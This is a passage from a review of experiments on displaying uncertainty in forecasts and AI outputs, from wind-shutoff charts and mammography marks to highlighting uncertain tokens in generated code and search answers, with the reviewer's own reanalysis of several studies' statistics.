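Fygenson and colleagues took blur, transparency and hue from the 2012 work and tested how they affect decisions. They ran three preregistered experiments, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. American participants recruited online played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next, drawn as a line inside a band that covered the middle 50% of simulated outcomes. If the wind went above 50 miles per hour with the power on, it could start a fire, but cutting the power also had a cost. The bonus for each choice was:

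| | Wind stays below 50 mph | Wind goes above 50 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the circuit on | gain 5 cents | lose 10 cents |
| Turn it off | lose 2 cents | gain 3 cents |

If q is the chance that the wind goes above 50, the average payoff in cents is 5 − 15q for leaving the circuit on and −2 + 5q for turning it off. The two are equal at q = 0.35. The charts near this boundary showed chances of 25% and 50%, so the best rule was to leave the circuit on at 25% or below and turn it off at 50% or above. Participants had to pass checks on these rules before they started. They didn't learn their total bonus until the end, so they couldn't adjust their strategy to the results.

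In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts showing chances of dangerous wind from 0% to 95%. The charts had either no caption or one describing expert forecasters' confidence in the forecast as low or high. Low confidence changed decisions in opposite directions on the two sides of the boundary. Compared with no caption, it raised the odds of a shut-off by about 84% at a 25% chance, but lowered them by about 26% at a 50% chance and about 42% at a 75% chance. An 84% rise in the odds would turn a 40% shut-off rate into 55%, and a 42% fall would turn a 70% rate into 58%. High confidence made a clear difference only at a 95% chance, where it increased shut-offs. Perhaps people assume that a forecast without a caption comes from a confident forecaster.

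Fygenson and colleagues conclude that low confidence made people less sure what the forecast called for, but they leave open how much it should have changed people's decisions. One reasonable response to a doubtful forecast is to move one's estimate towards the usual chance of dangerous wind. Someone who sees 25% would then turn the circuit off only if they thought the usual chance was above 35%, and someone who sees 50% would leave it on only if they thought the usual chance was below 35%. No single belief about the usual chance justifies both changes. However, the results are averages across participants who may have had different beliefs, so they don't prove that any one person was inconsistent.

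### Words, icons and changes to the chart

The second experiment, with 314 people, added icons to the caption. Lower confidence made the icon blurrier for one group, more transparent for another, and redder for a third, on a scale from green through yellow to red. A fourth group saw only the words. The third experiment, with 312 people, applied the encodings to the forecast band itself. Both experiments added a medium level of confidence and used only chances of 5%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Each participant saw 24 charts with a single type of encoding.

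Blurring the band would have changed its apparent width, so Fygenson and colleagues drew a blurred grey "fog" around it and made the fog darker as confidence fell.

The earlier pattern largely returned, with low confidence generally raising shut-offs at 25% and lowering them at 50% and 75%. The researchers had also predicted that this pattern would vary with the encoding, and they found no evidence that it did. In further analyses that they had not planned in advance, two of the six visual encodings differed from text:

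| Encoding | Effect of low confidence on shut-offs, relative to text (95% interval) | Rated as a sign of uncertainty | Rated as a sign of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue icon | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) | similar to text | more than text |
| Blurred icon | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) | less than text | less than text |
| Transparent icon | 2.6 (1.7 to 3.9) | less than text | less than text |
| Hue on the band | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) | similar to text | more than text |
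| Fog around the band | 1.9 (1.2 to 2.9) | less than text | similar to text |
| Transparent band | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) | less than text | less than text |

The second column converts the published estimates into ratios. A value of 1 means that going from high to low confidence changed the odds of a shut-off by the same factor as it did with text. A value above 1 means that low confidence increased the odds of a shut-off more than it did with text.

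According to Fygenson and colleagues, the transparent icon and the fog increased the difference between low and high confidence below the boundary and reduced it above. Their estimates can be described more simply, because the best-fitting statistical model has one shift per encoding that is the same at every level of risk. Showing low confidence with either encoding made people more cautious than the word "low" did. At 25% risk, this extra caution added to the word's effect, and at 50% and 75% it counteracted that effect. This might suit a designer who wants low-confidence forecasts to prompt safer choices, but it also means more needless shut-offs when the wind is unlikely to be dangerous.

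There is only limited evidence that the other four encodings work like text. The intervals for three of them extend to about 2, so the experiments could have missed a sizeable difference. The icons also appeared with captions, so participants who ignored the icon could still have read the words. For the third experiment, the researchers reused the text group from the second, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see text or a modified band.

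### Whether intuitive marks change decisions

After making their decisions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how logical their encoding was as a sign of uncertainty and as a sign of danger. They also rated the reverse of the rule they had used, such as sharper icons for lower confidence. Text was the most intuitive sign of uncertainty, but hue was not clearly worse, although it had done poorly in 2012. The choice of hues probably matters, since red, yellow and green are a familiar code. Participants had also just used that code on 24 charts, which may have made it seem more natural.

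Ratings of intuitiveness were a poor guide to how the encodings affected decisions. Participants found the blurred icon, the transparent icon and the transparent band less intuitive than text, but only the transparent icon had a clearly different effect on their decisions, though its rating was close to those of the other two. The fog had the lowest rating and did change decisions, so a very poor rating may be a useful warning. But six encodings are too few to establish a general rule.

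Danger ratings don't explain the decisions either. Participants associated the hue scale with danger more than any other encoding, yet its effect wasn't clearly different from that of text. They associated the dark fog with danger more than they did the blurred icon, which fits the tendency to read darker colours as "more". Fygenson and colleagues suggest that this may explain the extra caution, but the transparent icon produced at least as much, even though participants thought it a poor sign of danger. These charts also concerned a real hazard, so reading red as danger may have done less harm here than it would on the traveller's screen.

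The effect of the medium confidence level was not consistently different from that of high confidence, so Fygenson and colleagues suggest that designers may gain nothing by including a medium level.

### From a forecaster's confidence to a model's

The captions and marks in these experiments expressed human forecasters' confidence. An AI forecast could have the same two parts, with a predicted chance of dangerous wind and a separate mark for epistemic uncertainty, which here comes from limited knowledge of similar conditions. A single percentage usually leaves out this uncertainty.

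Some results should carry over to model uncertainty because they depend on what people see rather than on the source of the uncertainty. Blur will make a band look wider whether it shows a forecaster's uncertainty or a model's, and many people will associate red with danger in both cases. It is less certain that the effects on decisions will be the same size. People may assume that an expert has a good reason for doubt, such as a faulty wind sensor, and give a model's score more or less weight than they would give the expert's doubt. The experiments also can't provide rates of overreliance and underreliance, because a forecast of a 25% chance isn't right or wrong on a single occasion.

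Real operators may also behave differently from online participants. In earlier work on a similar task, which Fygenson and colleagues cite, different displays of uncertainty had similar effects on experienced grid operators and lay people, but the operators tolerated much less risk. An encoding that makes lay people more cautious may therefore have less effect on the decisions of operators, who are already cautious.

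### When each encoding has its own task

Fygenson and colleagues could compare encodings because everyone faced the same decision. Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Trusting AI*, tested size, colour saturation and transparency on 147 people, but used each encoding in a different game. Participants chose the next move in nine still scenes. They saw each scene first with a prediction alone, then with its uncertainty added. The researchers told them that an AI system had made the predictions, but people had made them.

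| Game | First version | Version with uncertainty | Scenes | Participants who changed their moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football penalty | shots in two shades of green, brighter for better chances | several shades of green | 3 | 56% |
| Pac-Man | an arrow for a ghost's most likely path | up to four arrows, thicker for likelier paths | 4 | 24% |
| Minesweeper | one colour for safe squares, another for mines | the same colours, fainter for less confident predictions | 2 | 11% |

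The encoding and the task changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects or show that saturation is the best way to make people reconsider. Players had different reasons to reconsider in each game. In the penalty game, six targets shared two shades at first, so several looked equally good until the extra shades separated them. In Pac-Man, the second version showed possible paths that the first had left out. In Minesweeper, a player who had already chosen a square marked as safe had no reason to move unless that square turned out to be faint.

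The way Reyes and colleagues counted changes may also have contributed. Overall, they counted participants as having changed their decisions if they chose a different move in more than half of the scenes. If the same rule applied within each game, a participant had to change two of three penalties, three of four Pac-Man moves, or both Minesweeper moves. Someone with an even chance of changing each move would be counted 50%, 31% and 25% of the time, respectively. These percentages fall in the same order as the published results, even though the calculation assumes no difference between the encodings.

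The version with uncertainty also always came second, and no group saw the plain version twice, so some people may have changed their move just because they had another look. The results don't show whether the changes were improvements either, because the predictions didn't come from a real model and the researchers measured whether people changed their move, not whether the move succeeded.

Participants also rated their trust in AI and their confidence in their own move on 10-point scales. On average, trust rose by 1.00 point with size and 0.37 with saturation, and hardly changed with transparency. Confidence rose by 0.64 with size and 0.28 with saturation, and fell by 0.40 with transparency. Reyes and colleagues conclude that size had the greatest effect on both.

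The published statistics don't support an effect as large as the one they report. For trust and for confidence alike, the paper gives F(2,438) = 4.375, p < 0.001 and an effect size (ω²) of 0.214. It is very unlikely that two different sets of ratings would produce exactly the same F, so at least one result is probably a copying error. The effect size is also wrong for that F. It estimates the share of the variation in the ratings that the encodings account for, and with three ratings from each of 147 people, or 441 in all, it should be

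ω² = 2(F − 1) / [2(F − 1) + 441] = 6.75 / 447.75 ≈ 0.015.

The encodings therefore account for about 1.5% of the variation, not 21%, and the p-value should be about 0.013. The published averages and standard deviations give an F of about 4 for either set of ratings, so it doesn't matter much which set the printed F belongs to. The analysis also treated the three ratings from each person as if they came from three different people.

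Participants found saturation more intuitive than size and preferred it, but here, too, the more intuitive encoding didn't increase their trust more. Each encoding had its own game, so these ratings may partly reflect differences between the games.

### Trusting a display and using it selectively

In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty makes people rely on a model more selectively. Online workers predicted the percentile rank of each applicant to a graduate school. A simple statistical model also predicted the rank, using the applicant's test scores, grades and other details. Workers then submitted either the model's prediction or their own, and earned a larger bonus for smaller errors.

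The model's prediction appeared alone, with a violin plot, or with question marks. The violin plot, a shape that is wider at more probable values, showed the range of plausible percentiles. The question marks showed only a rough level of uncertainty, with more gold symbols for more uncertainty. Before starting, workers watched a tutorial, passed a quiz on both displays, and saw ten of the model's predictions with the correct answers.

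Each worker judged six applicants, three with low model uncertainty and three with high, and saw the same six with every display. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people and then repeated it with 27 others and a new set of applicants. The share of trials in which workers chose the model's prediction was:

| Model uncertainty | Group | Prediction only | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
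| Low | first | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low | second | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High | first | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High | second | 38% | 44% | 30% |

When the model's uncertainty was low, showing it made workers more likely to choose the model's prediction, multiplying the odds by 1.56 in the first group and 1.85 in the second. The paper also describes this as a rise from 35–40% to 60–65%, which contradicts its graph and seems to come from treating an odds ratio as the odds themselves. When uncertainty was high, the two displays together had no significant effect.

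Zhao and colleagues found signs that the question marks worked better than the violin plot, but the direct comparisons were inconsistent. The difference was significant only for low uncertainty in the first group and only for high uncertainty in the second. The results were more consistent for how much more often people chose the model when its uncertainty was low than when it was high. With the prediction alone, this gap was 1 percentage point in the first group and 18 in the second. Question marks increased it to 22 and 40 points, a gain of just over 20 points in both groups. The violin plot increased it to 12 and 25. Workers also cited the model's uncertainty more often as the reason for their choice when they saw question marks.

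Yet workers in both groups rated the model as more reliable, and said they trusted it more, when they saw the violin plot than when they saw question marks. A team that chose between the displays by questionnaire would have picked the one that people used less selectively. The violin plot may have seemed more trustworthy because it gave more detail, while a count of symbols was easier to turn into a choice. The displays differed in both shape and amount of detail, so we can't tell from this experiment which made the difference. A violin plot next to a label such as "high uncertainty" might have combined the advantages of both displays.

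Neither display made workers' final predictions significantly more accurate. For the high-uncertainty applicants, workers' average error was about five percentile points smaller when they could see the model's prediction than when they had only the applicant's details. The model was evidently still useful in these cases, which counts against Zhao and colleagues' assumption that people should accept its prediction when its uncertainty is low and reject it when its uncertainty is high. The workers who predicted incomes for Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had the same difficulty.

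People's trust in a forecast also did not match the quality of their decisions in a comparison of speech, text and charts. In *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), participants decided on 12 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and a frozen road without salt cost $3,000, so the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants received five real cents for every $1,000 they had left. Each heard a computer voice give the temperature forecast, read it as text, or saw it as a chart. The spoken and written versions both gave the most likely low, the range with a 50% chance, and the extremes.

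In the first experiment, with 109 people, most decisions followed the best rule, but people who heard the forecast took more risks than those who saw a chart. They salted only once the forecast was about half a degree Fahrenheit colder than it needed to be. They also trusted the forecast most, rating it 9–17% higher than people who read it as text and 6–14% higher than those who saw charts. People who read the text decided about as well as those who saw charts, but were less confident in their choices.

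A second experiment, with 396 people, repeated these conditions and added others. People again trusted speech more than charts, but this time speech didn't lead to riskier decisions. The finding about trust is therefore more dependable than the one about risk. People were again less confident with text, but this time compared with speech rather than charts. Stokes and colleagues measured trust by asking how useful, clear and accurate the forecast was, so their result is partly about perceived reliability. People could also give a spoken forecast a high score because the voice was clear, without believing that the forecast itself was better.

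They also varied how uncertain each version seemed by adding words such as "might" to the text, slowing the voice and inserting pauses, and replacing dot plots with smooth or sketchy shapes. In the first experiment, these changes made no measurable difference to decisions, confidence or trust. In the second, the less precise versions used in both experiments led to somewhat more cautious decisions, but caution didn't rise steadily across all five levels of expressed uncertainty. The forecasts already contained numbers or a visible range, so participants may have had little use for these added cues. The experiments also used weather forecasts rather than an AI system's statements about its own answers, where a hedge may be the only sign of doubt a person gets.

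The tasks and outcomes in these experiments differ too much to produce a single ranking of encodings:

| Source | Task | Encodings | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacEachren and colleagues | rate map symbols | blur, location, transparency, hue and others | intuitiveness | blur and location highest, transparency moderate, hue low |
| Fygenson and colleagues | cut the power before dangerous wind | text; blur, transparency and hue as icons or on the chart | shut-offs; ratings of intuitiveness | most encodings not clearly different from text; more caution with transparent icons and dark fog |
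| Reyes and colleagues | choose moves in three games | size, saturation and transparency, each in its own game | changed moves; trust; confidence | most changes with saturation, but encoding and game inseparable; small effects on ratings |
| Zhao and colleagues | predict applicants' rank | no uncertainty, violin plot, question marks | use of the model; error; trust | more selective use with question marks, more trust with the violin plot, no significant gain in accuracy |
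| Stokes and colleagues | decide whether to salt roads | speech, text, charts | salting; confidence; trust | more trust in speech than in charts; riskier decisions with speech in one experiment of two |

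## How marks of uncertainty direct attention

The eye sees fine detail only in a small area around the point where it is looking, so people take in a screen through a series of brief stops, called fixations. Where the eye stops next depends partly on the person's goal, so a traveller checking a departure time looks for digits. It also depends on salience, which is how strongly part of a display stands out from its surroundings in colour, contrast or movement. Salience doesn't depend on meaning, so a single orange word in a paragraph of black text attracts the eye whether orange stands for "doubtful", "verified" or "sponsored", and the reader works out which only afterwards.

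### Vivid marks and faded marks

Suppose an AI system writes the traveller a paragraph about the journey. Three details in it are doubtful: the gate, the walking time to the gate, and the time of the last bus. The designer could mark them in opposite ways:

| Display | What stands out | What the traveller may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Orange background behind the three details | the doubtful details | a mistake in the plain text |
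| The three details in pale grey, the rest in black | the text the model is sure of | the doubtful details |

Both displays show the same confidence values, but the first draws the traveller's attention to what needs checking and the second draws it away. A single pale word in a black line can still stand out because it differs from the words around it, but its low contrast with the page makes it less conspicuous and harder to read.

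The designer of a scan display also has to decide whether the most vivid colour marks the highest chance of a tumour or the greatest uncertainty. Suppose a model gives three regions a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of containing a tumour. The first region would be the most vivid if colour showed the chance of a tumour, but the second would be if it showed uncertainty, because the model is fairly sure about the other two. A doctor searching for tumours needs to look at both the first and second regions, so a display of uncertainty alone would draw attention away from the most likely tumour.

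### Graded marks in visual search

Software for finding tumours or objects in images usually draws a box or circle around any region that scores above a threshold. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared this "hard" highlighting with "soft" highlighting, which grows stronger as the model's score rises.

Kneusel and Mozer first asked people to find every 2 in grids of handwritten digits. A simulated classifier gave each digit a score, and the software drew high-scoring digits darker. This highlighting helped even when the classifier was poor. With the weakest classifier that beat chance, people had found 54% of the targets halfway through the trial, compared with 49% without highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several analyses of these data, so this small gain is uncertain. In another experiment, 41 people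 found targets faster with graded shades than with only two shades, one for scores above 0.5 and one for scores below.

Kneusel and Mozer then trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in grey satellite photographs. Soft highlighting tinted the photograph red, more vividly where the network's score was higher, but kept the pattern of light and dark so people could still inspect the buildings. Hard highlighting drew red boxes around places that scored above 0.5. In each of two experiments, 90 online workers searched 36 photographs, two-thirds of which contained one restaurant. In the first, workers could keep clicking until they found the restaurant or gave up, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. In the second, they submitted one answer and then learned whether it was right.

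| | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, repeated clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′), one answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The d′ scale measures sensitivity and is 0 for someone who is guessing. Both kinds of highlighting led people to report more restaurants that weren't there, but sensitivity still rose. People with either kind of highlighting also outperformed the network, whose d′ was about 2.0 to 2.2. The advantage of the tint over boxes was less certain in the one-answer experiment, where the difference in individual sensitivity was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

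The tint helped most clearly with restaurants that the boxes missed. The network scored about a quarter of the restaurants below 0.5, so they had no box. With boxes, a restaurant scoring 0.45 looked the same as an empty field scoring 0.01, but the tint still coloured the restaurant faintly red. In the repeated-click experiment, people found more of these low-scoring restaurants with the tint than with boxes or no highlighting. The tint also makes false alarms less prominent, because a car park scoring 0.55 gets a pale patch instead of a full box. In an earlier experiment in which every photograph contained a restaurant, people made an average of 3.6 wrong clicks per photograph with the tint, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 without highlighting.

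Grading can't help when the model is confidently wrong, because a restaurant that scores 0.01 stays grey while other places turn red. People also took longer with the tint to decide that a photograph had no restaurant (11.3 seconds, compared with 9.6 with boxes and 9.4 without highlighting). That could add a lot of time to work where most images contain no target. A tinted area also differs from a box in ways other than grading, but the digit experiment, which used shades of grey for both versions, suggests that grading itself helps.

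### Missed targets outside the marks

People rarely search an entire image. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) notes that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and that checking every item is usually difficult or impossible. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it shows no lesion, and that 24% to 36% of missed lesions are in areas they never searched. A mark that attracts the eye can therefore reduce how much people search the rest of the image.

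Kneusel and Mozer summarise several experiments on this drawback. Krupinski and colleagues (1993) circled one region on each chest X-ray they showed to trainee radiologists. The circles were uninformative, because only half of them contained a tumour. The trainees still became better at judging what was inside the circle and worse at finding tumours outside it. Drew and colleagues (2012) found the same trade-off when people looked for a letter T among Ls in cloudy images, and eye tracking confirmed that marks narrowed the search. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that people missed twice as many targets when the software marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing.

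The accuracy of the marks affects whether they help overall. Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the quality of the marks shown to qualified radiologists. Marks that covered 90% of the targets, with one false mark for every two images, improved the radiologists' performance. Performance fell when the marks covered fewer targets or included more false alarms, mainly because radiologists missed more of the unmarked targets.

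In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme to read 60 cases unaided, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The system had failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Misdirected gaze may explain only part of this fall. The set also had 14 cancer-free cases with false AI marks, and the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes mean readers called women back less often in the second round. They may have been reassured by unmarked images, or may have become less willing to call women back in general. The unaided round always came first, so the experiment can't rule out the second explanation. The system was also wrong on nearly half the cases, by design, so the result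 doesn't show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

Marks can narrow or widen a radiologist's search of an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without AI marks that carried scores from 1 to 100. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). But in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues found that radiologists covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs on chest X-rays when a box correctly marked the lesion. The radiologists also reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image.

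Matsumoto and colleagues tested only three readers, who always saw the boxes in the first session, so the readers may have been more thorough in that session for reasons other than the boxes. Still, the individual results show how much one reader depended on the boxes, which an average would hide. On 12 X-rays with a lesion but no box, this reader's accuracy fell from 67% without the box display to 17% with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. The same reader was also the fastest, covered the least of the lungs, and gave the answer implied by the boxes in 95% of all cases.

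A designer can reduce this drawback by delaying the marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks shown alongside the mammogram with marks shown only after people had searched and answered. People missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came later, with no increase in false alarms. When the marks were right, however, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because some people were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. For text, a similar design would let the traveller read the paragraph once in plain black before the orange appeared.

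### Dense marks and habituation

A mark stands out only if it differs from its surroundings. Three orange words are easy to spot in a black paragraph, but none stands out if half the words are orange. Each additional mark also takes time to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in the breast-screening experiment rose from 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Cases with many marks may also have been harder to read, so the marks may not account for all nine seconds.

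Lowering the threshold usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose a 200-word answer has three wrong words. A strict threshold marks six words, including two of the wrong ones, so one check in three finds a mistake. A looser threshold marks 40 words, including all three wrong ones, so the reader must make 34 more checks to find one more mistake. The satellite photographs had a similar problem, with six boxes each on average but never more than one restaurant.

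Ranking the marks is one way to limit the load on readers. *U-Lens* (2026), a design for long AI answers, lists uncertain passages beside the text in order of priority and lets readers set how high a passage must rank to appear. Readers with time for only two checks can then check the two highest-ranked passages instead of the first two marked on the page. However, a poor ranking would draw their attention away from mistakes, just as a poor mark would.

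Repeated marks of uncertainty can lose their effect even if there are few on each screen. One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring, as when they stop noticing the hum of a fridge. People can also learn to ignore marks that have rarely helped them find a mistake. The two processes look alike in eye-tracking data but call for different remedies. A new colour might restore attention lost to habituation, but readers who have good reason to think the marks are useless need more accurate ones.

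The experiments described here are too short to show how much attention to the marks fades over months of daily use. Most lasted a single session, and those with two sessions used the second to compare displays. Participants were also seeing the marks for the first time, so the results may overstate how strongly the marks would attract an experienced user's attention.

### Looking at a mark and using it

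*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Attention, Arousal and Auditor Judgment* (Sanderson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) studied where people look and also what they conclude, which eye tracking alone does not show. Auditors may use an AI system's estimate to judge whether a figure in a company's accounts is reasonable, and the answer can depend on the width of the estimate's margin of error. In the first experiment, some participants saw the margin drawn in the chart. Others saw a chart without it and read the margin in accompanying text, as is common in current practice.

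The researchers recorded eye movements and pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort and arousal. Participants who saw the margin in the chart paid more attention to the uncertainty, looking at its upper and lower bounds more often and examining it for longer. They were also more likely to make decisions consistent with the uncertainty. In the second experiment, experienced auditors from the four largest accounting firms were more likely to use uncertainty appropriately when the chart showed it.

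In the first experiment, both groups could find the margin of error, so the advantage probably came from how it was presented. Looking longer may not have caused the better decisions, because a drawn range also makes it easier to see whether a company's figure falls inside it, which could improve decisions on its own.

A display can also change how people look at things outside it. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images while a webcam tracked their eyes. When they had AI help, all of them saw a summary of whether the pills' colour, shape and markings matched, and half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the model. A green peak in the histogram meant high confidence, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant low confidence.

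The pharmacists looked at the histogram first in only 5.1% of trials but last in 50.6%, so they seem to have used it as a final check. They typically spent about a quarter of a second on it. Its bright colours evidently didn't make them start there, perhaps because of its position or because they already had a routine. Pharmacists who had the histogram also looked longer at the dispensed pills, for a median of 0.92 seconds compared with 0.80 for those who saw only the summary.

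The paper treats this extra time as a possible sign of overload and favours the simpler display. But in the same trial, pharmacists with the histogram generally decided faster and were better protected against bad advice to approve the wrong pills. The extra tenth of a second they spent looking at the pills may have been careful checking rather than confusion, and gaze duration alone can't show which.

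More attention to advice may not change whether people accept it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 nurses and ward managers AI suggestions for changing a shift plan, with and without short explanations. With explanations, the share of gaze on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. But participants accepted almost the same number of the six suggestions, on average 4.50 with explanations and 4.44 without. They may have looked at the suggestions longer only because there were more words to read. This eye-tracking comparison tested explanations rather than marks of uncertainty, but a longer label beside an uncertain output could have the same effect on gaze.

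Decisions can also change much more than gaze does. When the breast-screening readers viewed cancers that the AI system had failed to mark, their detection rate fell by almost half, but their fixation rate fell by only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, though an average rate can't show how often this happened.

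A mark can even reassure people about the region it marks. In one cancer-free case from that experiment, the AI system marked three regions, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers reported a suspicious finding without AI, but only two did with the marks. Gommers similarly suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second look. The mark may have drawn readers' attention to a region, and the score may then have influenced how they judged it.

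Some people do not act on marks of uncertainty. In the experiment on medical answers by Villavicencio and colleagues, 21 participants received uncertainty information but verified nothing. Some explained that they trusted the AI or that its answer was enough, so a brighter colour would probably not have changed their minds.

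## Highlighting uncertain words in generated text and code

A chatbot's answer or a block of generated code is often mostly right, with one or two mistakes. A single confidence score can't show where the mistakes are, so some designers highlight the words with the highest model uncertainty. Most of these displays estimate uncertainty from generation probability, which measures how predictable a word was rather than whether it is correct.

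The experiments below used language models that are now several generations old, and current models would avoid many of the mistakes that participants had to find. The results are still evidence of how people respond to highlighted words, although people used to better models may respond differently.

### Two ways to choose which code to highlight

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* reports a study in which 30 programmers at a large American technology company corrected Python programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written in June 2022. Every program contained errors. The programmers had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises, and could run the code and check it with automatic tests. Each programmer saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

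The researchers had already given the same programs to nine other programmers, six per exercise, to find the likely edits. The highlights marked every token that at least four of the six had changed or removed.

The two displays highlighted almost the same number of characters, but in different places. Low generation probabilities often occurred where the model could have continued in several ways, such as at "class", "if" and "return", at comparison operators, and at the names of new variables. Most of this code was correct. In one exercise, which asked for a number in base 7, the program added an extra "0" to every result. The edit-based display highlighted only that "0", and deleting it made the program pass all the tests. The probability-based display highlighted correct keywords instead.

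| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With the edit-based highlights, programmers finished about a minute sooner than with the probability-based ones and about 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, though the 40-second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the difference, because anyone who needed longer was counted as taking ten minutes. The differences in tests passed were not significant either, though an experiment with 30 people could have missed a sizeable effect.

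The researchers also checked whether highlighting a token made people more likely to change it. Programmers left 53.5% of the tokens that the edit-based display would have marked unchanged when the program had no highlights, but only 35.3% when the display marked them. For low-probability tokens, the share left unchanged fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. Programmers presumably saw nothing wrong with a highlighted "return" and left it alone.

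The paper also reports that people left unhighlighted code unchanged more often when other code had edit-based highlights. They kept 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens in that version, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in the version without highlights. But the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens, which people often changed. A fairer comparison would exclude faulty tokens from both percentages.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. Overall, 75.3% of tokens survived in the version with edit-based highlights. If h is the share of tokens with a highlight, then

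35.3h + 87.1(1 − h) = 75.3,

so h is about 0.23. Removing the same share of tokens from the version without highlights leaves a survival rate of (79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77, or about 87%. Programmers therefore seem to have left this code alone equally often in both versions. The estimate is only approximate because slightly different numbers of people did each exercise in each version.

### Why edit predictions would work less well in practice

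The edit-based display drew its predictions from people who had already corrected the same programs, an advantage no commercial tool would have. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of how its users had changed earlier suggestions. Those records would include changes made for taste, such as renaming a variable, and would omit mistakes that programmers usually overlook, so the tool might not highlight the mistakes people most need help finding.

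Even with this advantage, programmers rated the edit-based highlights as only about neutral in usefulness. Some complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete the token, add something, or rewrite the whole line. Less experienced programmers had more trouble knowing what to do. Across all three versions, people with under a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. One participant completely ignored the probability-based highlights because they were so frequent that they became "noise".

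After the exercises, the researchers showed the programmers several other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the error. Almost all rejected exact percentages because they had no time to interpret them, but some liked highlights of varying strength, which could help them decide where to look first. Others suggested marking whole lines, or blocks that do one job. But most of the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages, so the best level of detail may depend on whether someone is judging an answer or fixing it under time pressure.

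### Coloured figures in search answers

Highlights based on generation probability worked much better in a different task. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of the car-comparison study first released as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Participants chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length.

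In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Both groups were right more than 90% of the time on four easy comparisons. The fifth involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On this comparison, 47% of people using the AI tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the AI tool asked it again. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

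The second experiment tested whether colour would make people check. It involved 120 people, three comparisons and a tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw all measurements in plain text. Another saw measurements with a low generation probability in red, and a third saw low ones in red and high ones in green. All three groups did well on the first two comparisons. On the third, where the model's first answer was often wrong, the results were:

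| Display | Chose the right car | Rated reliability of results, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Both coloured displays roughly doubled accuracy, but more than four in ten people who saw them still chose the wrong car. People who saw plain text did worse than chance because the incorrect measurements pointed to the wrong car.

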